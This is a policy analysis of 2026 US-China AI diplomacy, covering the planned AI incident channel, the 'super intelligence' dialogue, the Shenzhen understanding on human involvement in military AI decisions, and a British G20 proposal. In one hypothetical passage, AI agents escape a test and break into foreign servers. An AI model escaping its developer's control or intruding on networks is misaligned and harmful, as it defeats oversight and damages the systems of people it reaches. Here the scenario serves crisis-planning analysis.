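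The leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The two governments apply "strategic stability", a strategists' term, to their whole relationship, including trade, so the phrase does not commit them to anything about weapons or AI.

The first US-China talks on AI under Trump took four months to arrange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as in-depth, constructive and "candid", a word diplomats often use to indicate disagreement.

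The most concrete proposal came from Bessent's team on the American side, which suggested an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Both men are mainly responsible for economic policy, and AI came up during trade consultations. This meant AI could be discussed at regular meetings by negotiators who already knew each other. It also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks, or one side could offer cooperation on safety in return for something unrelated.

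### Two texts of one agreement

The Washington summit did not produce a joint document on AI. Each government published its own account of the results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The Chinese document lists AI seventh of the eight.

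| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents | They agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents |

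The two texts match closely enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. They differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Because the American term "SI" covers all AI, when Trump says he and Xi discussed it, listeners can't tell whether they talked about today's models or machines that nobody has built. News reports have already treated the two as the same thing. This confusion could be serious, because an official in Beijing who received a warning of an "SI incident" would need to know which was involved.

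Both texts give a date for the next exchange but not for opening the channel. The Chinese text also says the two armed forces intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon set limits on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The Chinese Foreign Ministry was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a government can want regular talks and still refuse to let them produce rules.

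### How the incident channel would work

Suppose that an American developer's AI agents escape from a test one Saturday and start breaking into servers in several countries, including China. For a warning to reach Beijing in time to be useful, people would have to complete six steps:

1. *Detection.* The developer, or one of the victims, notices the intrusion and traces it to the agents.
2. *Report to the government.* The developer tells American officials what it knows.
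3. *Decision.* The officials judge whether the incident is serious enough to tell China.
4. *Warning.* They describe what happened, which systems are at risk and how to block the agents, and say that the attack was not deliberate.
5. *Receipt.* A Chinese duty officer confirms that the message is genuine and passes it to people who can protect the networks.
6. *Follow-up.* The two sides exchange questions and updates until they agree that the danger is over.

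The channel covers only the last three steps, so it can't carry a warning until the first three are complete. New York's 72-hour reports will go to the state government, not to the officials who would warn Beijing, and agents that copy themselves could spread widely in three days.

*The threshold for an alert.* Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The American proposal of "national security threats" is a high threshold, and the government with the most reason to keep quiet would decide whether an incident meets it. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, might not have qualified. If the threshold were very low, however, officials would receive warnings every day and stop reading them carefully.

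A better threshold would depend on facts that engineers can establish quickly. The governments could agree to warn each other whenever a model runs outside its developer's control for more than an hour, or enters a network in the other country without permission.

Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This works when a developer recognises its own system, but not when nobody can trace an attack, the situation that RAND's players found so dangerous. It is also unclear who should give the warning when criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese model that anyone can download. The channel would be more useful if each government could also use it to ask whether an incident involves the other side's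 models.

Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it, but the people who understand escaped models work in other agencies and in companies. In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so office hours in the two capitals don't overlap. The channel needs people on duty day and night who can read the other side's language and reach someone with authority.

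A government that received a warning would have to decide whether to believe it, because a state that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident. A state telling the truth could support its claim with records of what the agents did, but those records might reveal how capable the model was. The governments could agree in advance on what evidence to send, whether the receiver may publish it, and how long the receiver should wait before responding to an attack that the sender says was accidental. They have announced nothing about any of this so far.

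None of these problems is especially difficult, and the two governments could solve most of them without slowing any company's work. They could also test the line with simulated incidents to find out who fails to answer before a real one occurs. The 1963 hotline was working ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement, which already specified the cables and equipment. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither the United States nor China appears to have announced that the AI channel is open.

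Even a working channel might not have covered the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, because no model had escaped and nobody had attacked anything. A dangerous discovery can alarm a rival as much as an accident can, so the governments may want a separate rule for telling each other about such discoveries.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to move the dialogue forward and the competition to continue.

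The expected exchange of testing methods was the most substantial addition since September. It would add technical work to the dialogue, and much of that work could be fairly safe to share. But the expectation comes from an American speech. The Chinese summit text mentions only an exchange of views, and Beijing might have something less detailed in mind.

On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks planned for that month as due. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that a separate session had taken place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If they do, the dialogue has so far had much less time for technical detail than its name suggests. The session may also have been postponed, which would be a short delay by diplomatic standards but a more significant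 one given how quickly AI develops.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour. They also had to cover trade, farming, Iran and Taiwan, so they can't have spent long on AI. The three public accounts of what they said about it differ.

The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability". The account includes no agreement on guardrails or military AI.

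According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The reported agreement therefore comes from Trump's remarks in an interview, not from a document that both sides approved.

Trump's exact words are uncertain. BigGo Finance quotes him as saying that China has "limitless demand" for American crops, while Ng's version has "insatiable appetite", so BigGo Finance seems to have translated his remarks back into English from another language. The same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of "SI" and would not allow it, so by "guardrails" he probably did not mean limits on what American companies may build.

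### Human control of military decisions

The third account came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

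These two promises differ in scope. Warships already carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. A rule covering *any* military decision would forbid that, but a rule covering *major operations* would not. The second rule also leaves open whether a large cyberattack is a major operation, which would matter to a government worried about AI because an AI could launch such an attack in seconds.

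The word "involved" is vague too. It covers both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour before ordering a strike and one who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets. If the point is to prevent an accidental war, the officer needs enough time and information to say no.

The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons covers much less than the Shenzhen understanding but is better documented, because both governments published it. Only the American side has described the Shenzhen understanding in public, so Chinese generals have no public account from their own government to consult. Xi may well have agreed to it, since it fits his repeated calls for human control. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

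The leaders could easily improve it by publishing the same sentence in both languages and defining "major" and "involved". Outsiders still could not inspect a command system to check compliance, but each government could tell its own forces what the rule was. Both have good reason to follow it, because neither wants its own software to start a war.

### Miami and the next chance to settle the details

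The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year.

The themes of the G20's Miami summit include "supporting super intelligence" (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). That isn't encouraging for safety, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the Americans had cut back the G20's agenda. Any progress on AI in Miami is therefore more likely to come from Trump and Xi than from the other members.

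The two governments will again be short of time, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and they have yet to settle a set of tariff cuts. A useful result on AI would be modest and easy to recognise: dates for opening the incident channel and for the next session of the dialogue, and the names of the offices responsible for the channel.

### A real start or an empty gesture

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press after the Washington summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AP report, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also says that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

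Wang's point matters because so much now depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as they were both in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an understanding between leaders does not bind the next president. Officials who had worked together through several incidents would be harder to replace and might keep the channel open, as naval officers continued their annual meetings after Afghanistan.

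Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that the two governments may prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. That is reasonable if there is plenty of time, but an AI accident could happen before they get to AI.

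A sceptic would say that both countries are competing as hard as before. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Nothing the two governments have announced would make either country delay a model.

The sceptics are right about the race, but the incident channel was never meant to slow it. The more serious criticism is that the governments have not yet done the simple things they promised. It is easy to understand why a rival would be reluctant to accept inspectors, but its failure to name a duty officer suggests that the matter is a low priority or that the two sides disagree more than they admit.

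On the evidence so far, 2026 has brought real progress in what the leaders are willing to say, but only a little in what their governments do. The Geneva talks in 2024 ended without a plan to meet again. Both governments have now published nearly the same commitment to a dialogue and a channel, and American officials keep referring to it in public. But if an accident happened next week, officials would probably have to improvise, much as they would have in 2024.

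### What other countries can contribute

Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law on AI.

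The plan faces obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text it disliked, and Kratsios has already rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Chinese officials may also question Britain's independence, since it is a close American ally whose experts test Chinese models alongside American ones. A promise of human control broad enough for every member to sign might add little to the Bletchley Declaration.

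The part about disclosing incidents looks more promising. If the G20 agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident and what a report should contain, the United States and China could use the same definition in their own channel, and neither would have to accept the other's wording. Governments could agree on a reporting form without creating a regulator, so the Trump administration might find such an agreement easier to accept.

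Other countries also need the warnings. An escaped American or Chinese model could reach a hospital in India or a power grid in Brazil, and no one there would be warned through a channel that connects only Washington and Beijing. Those countries might also notice the problem first. They could join the channel later or sign similar agreements, as eleven NATO members did with Moscow after the American naval agreement.

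A country that both Washington and Beijing trust could help when they don't trust each other. Singapore, which already works on AI safety with researchers from many countries, is one candidate. Its experts could examine the records of a disputed incident and tell both governments whether it looked like an accident, without sharing everything they had seen. The two governments would have to agree to this before an incident, because neither is likely to accept the other's choice of investigator while its own networks are under attack.
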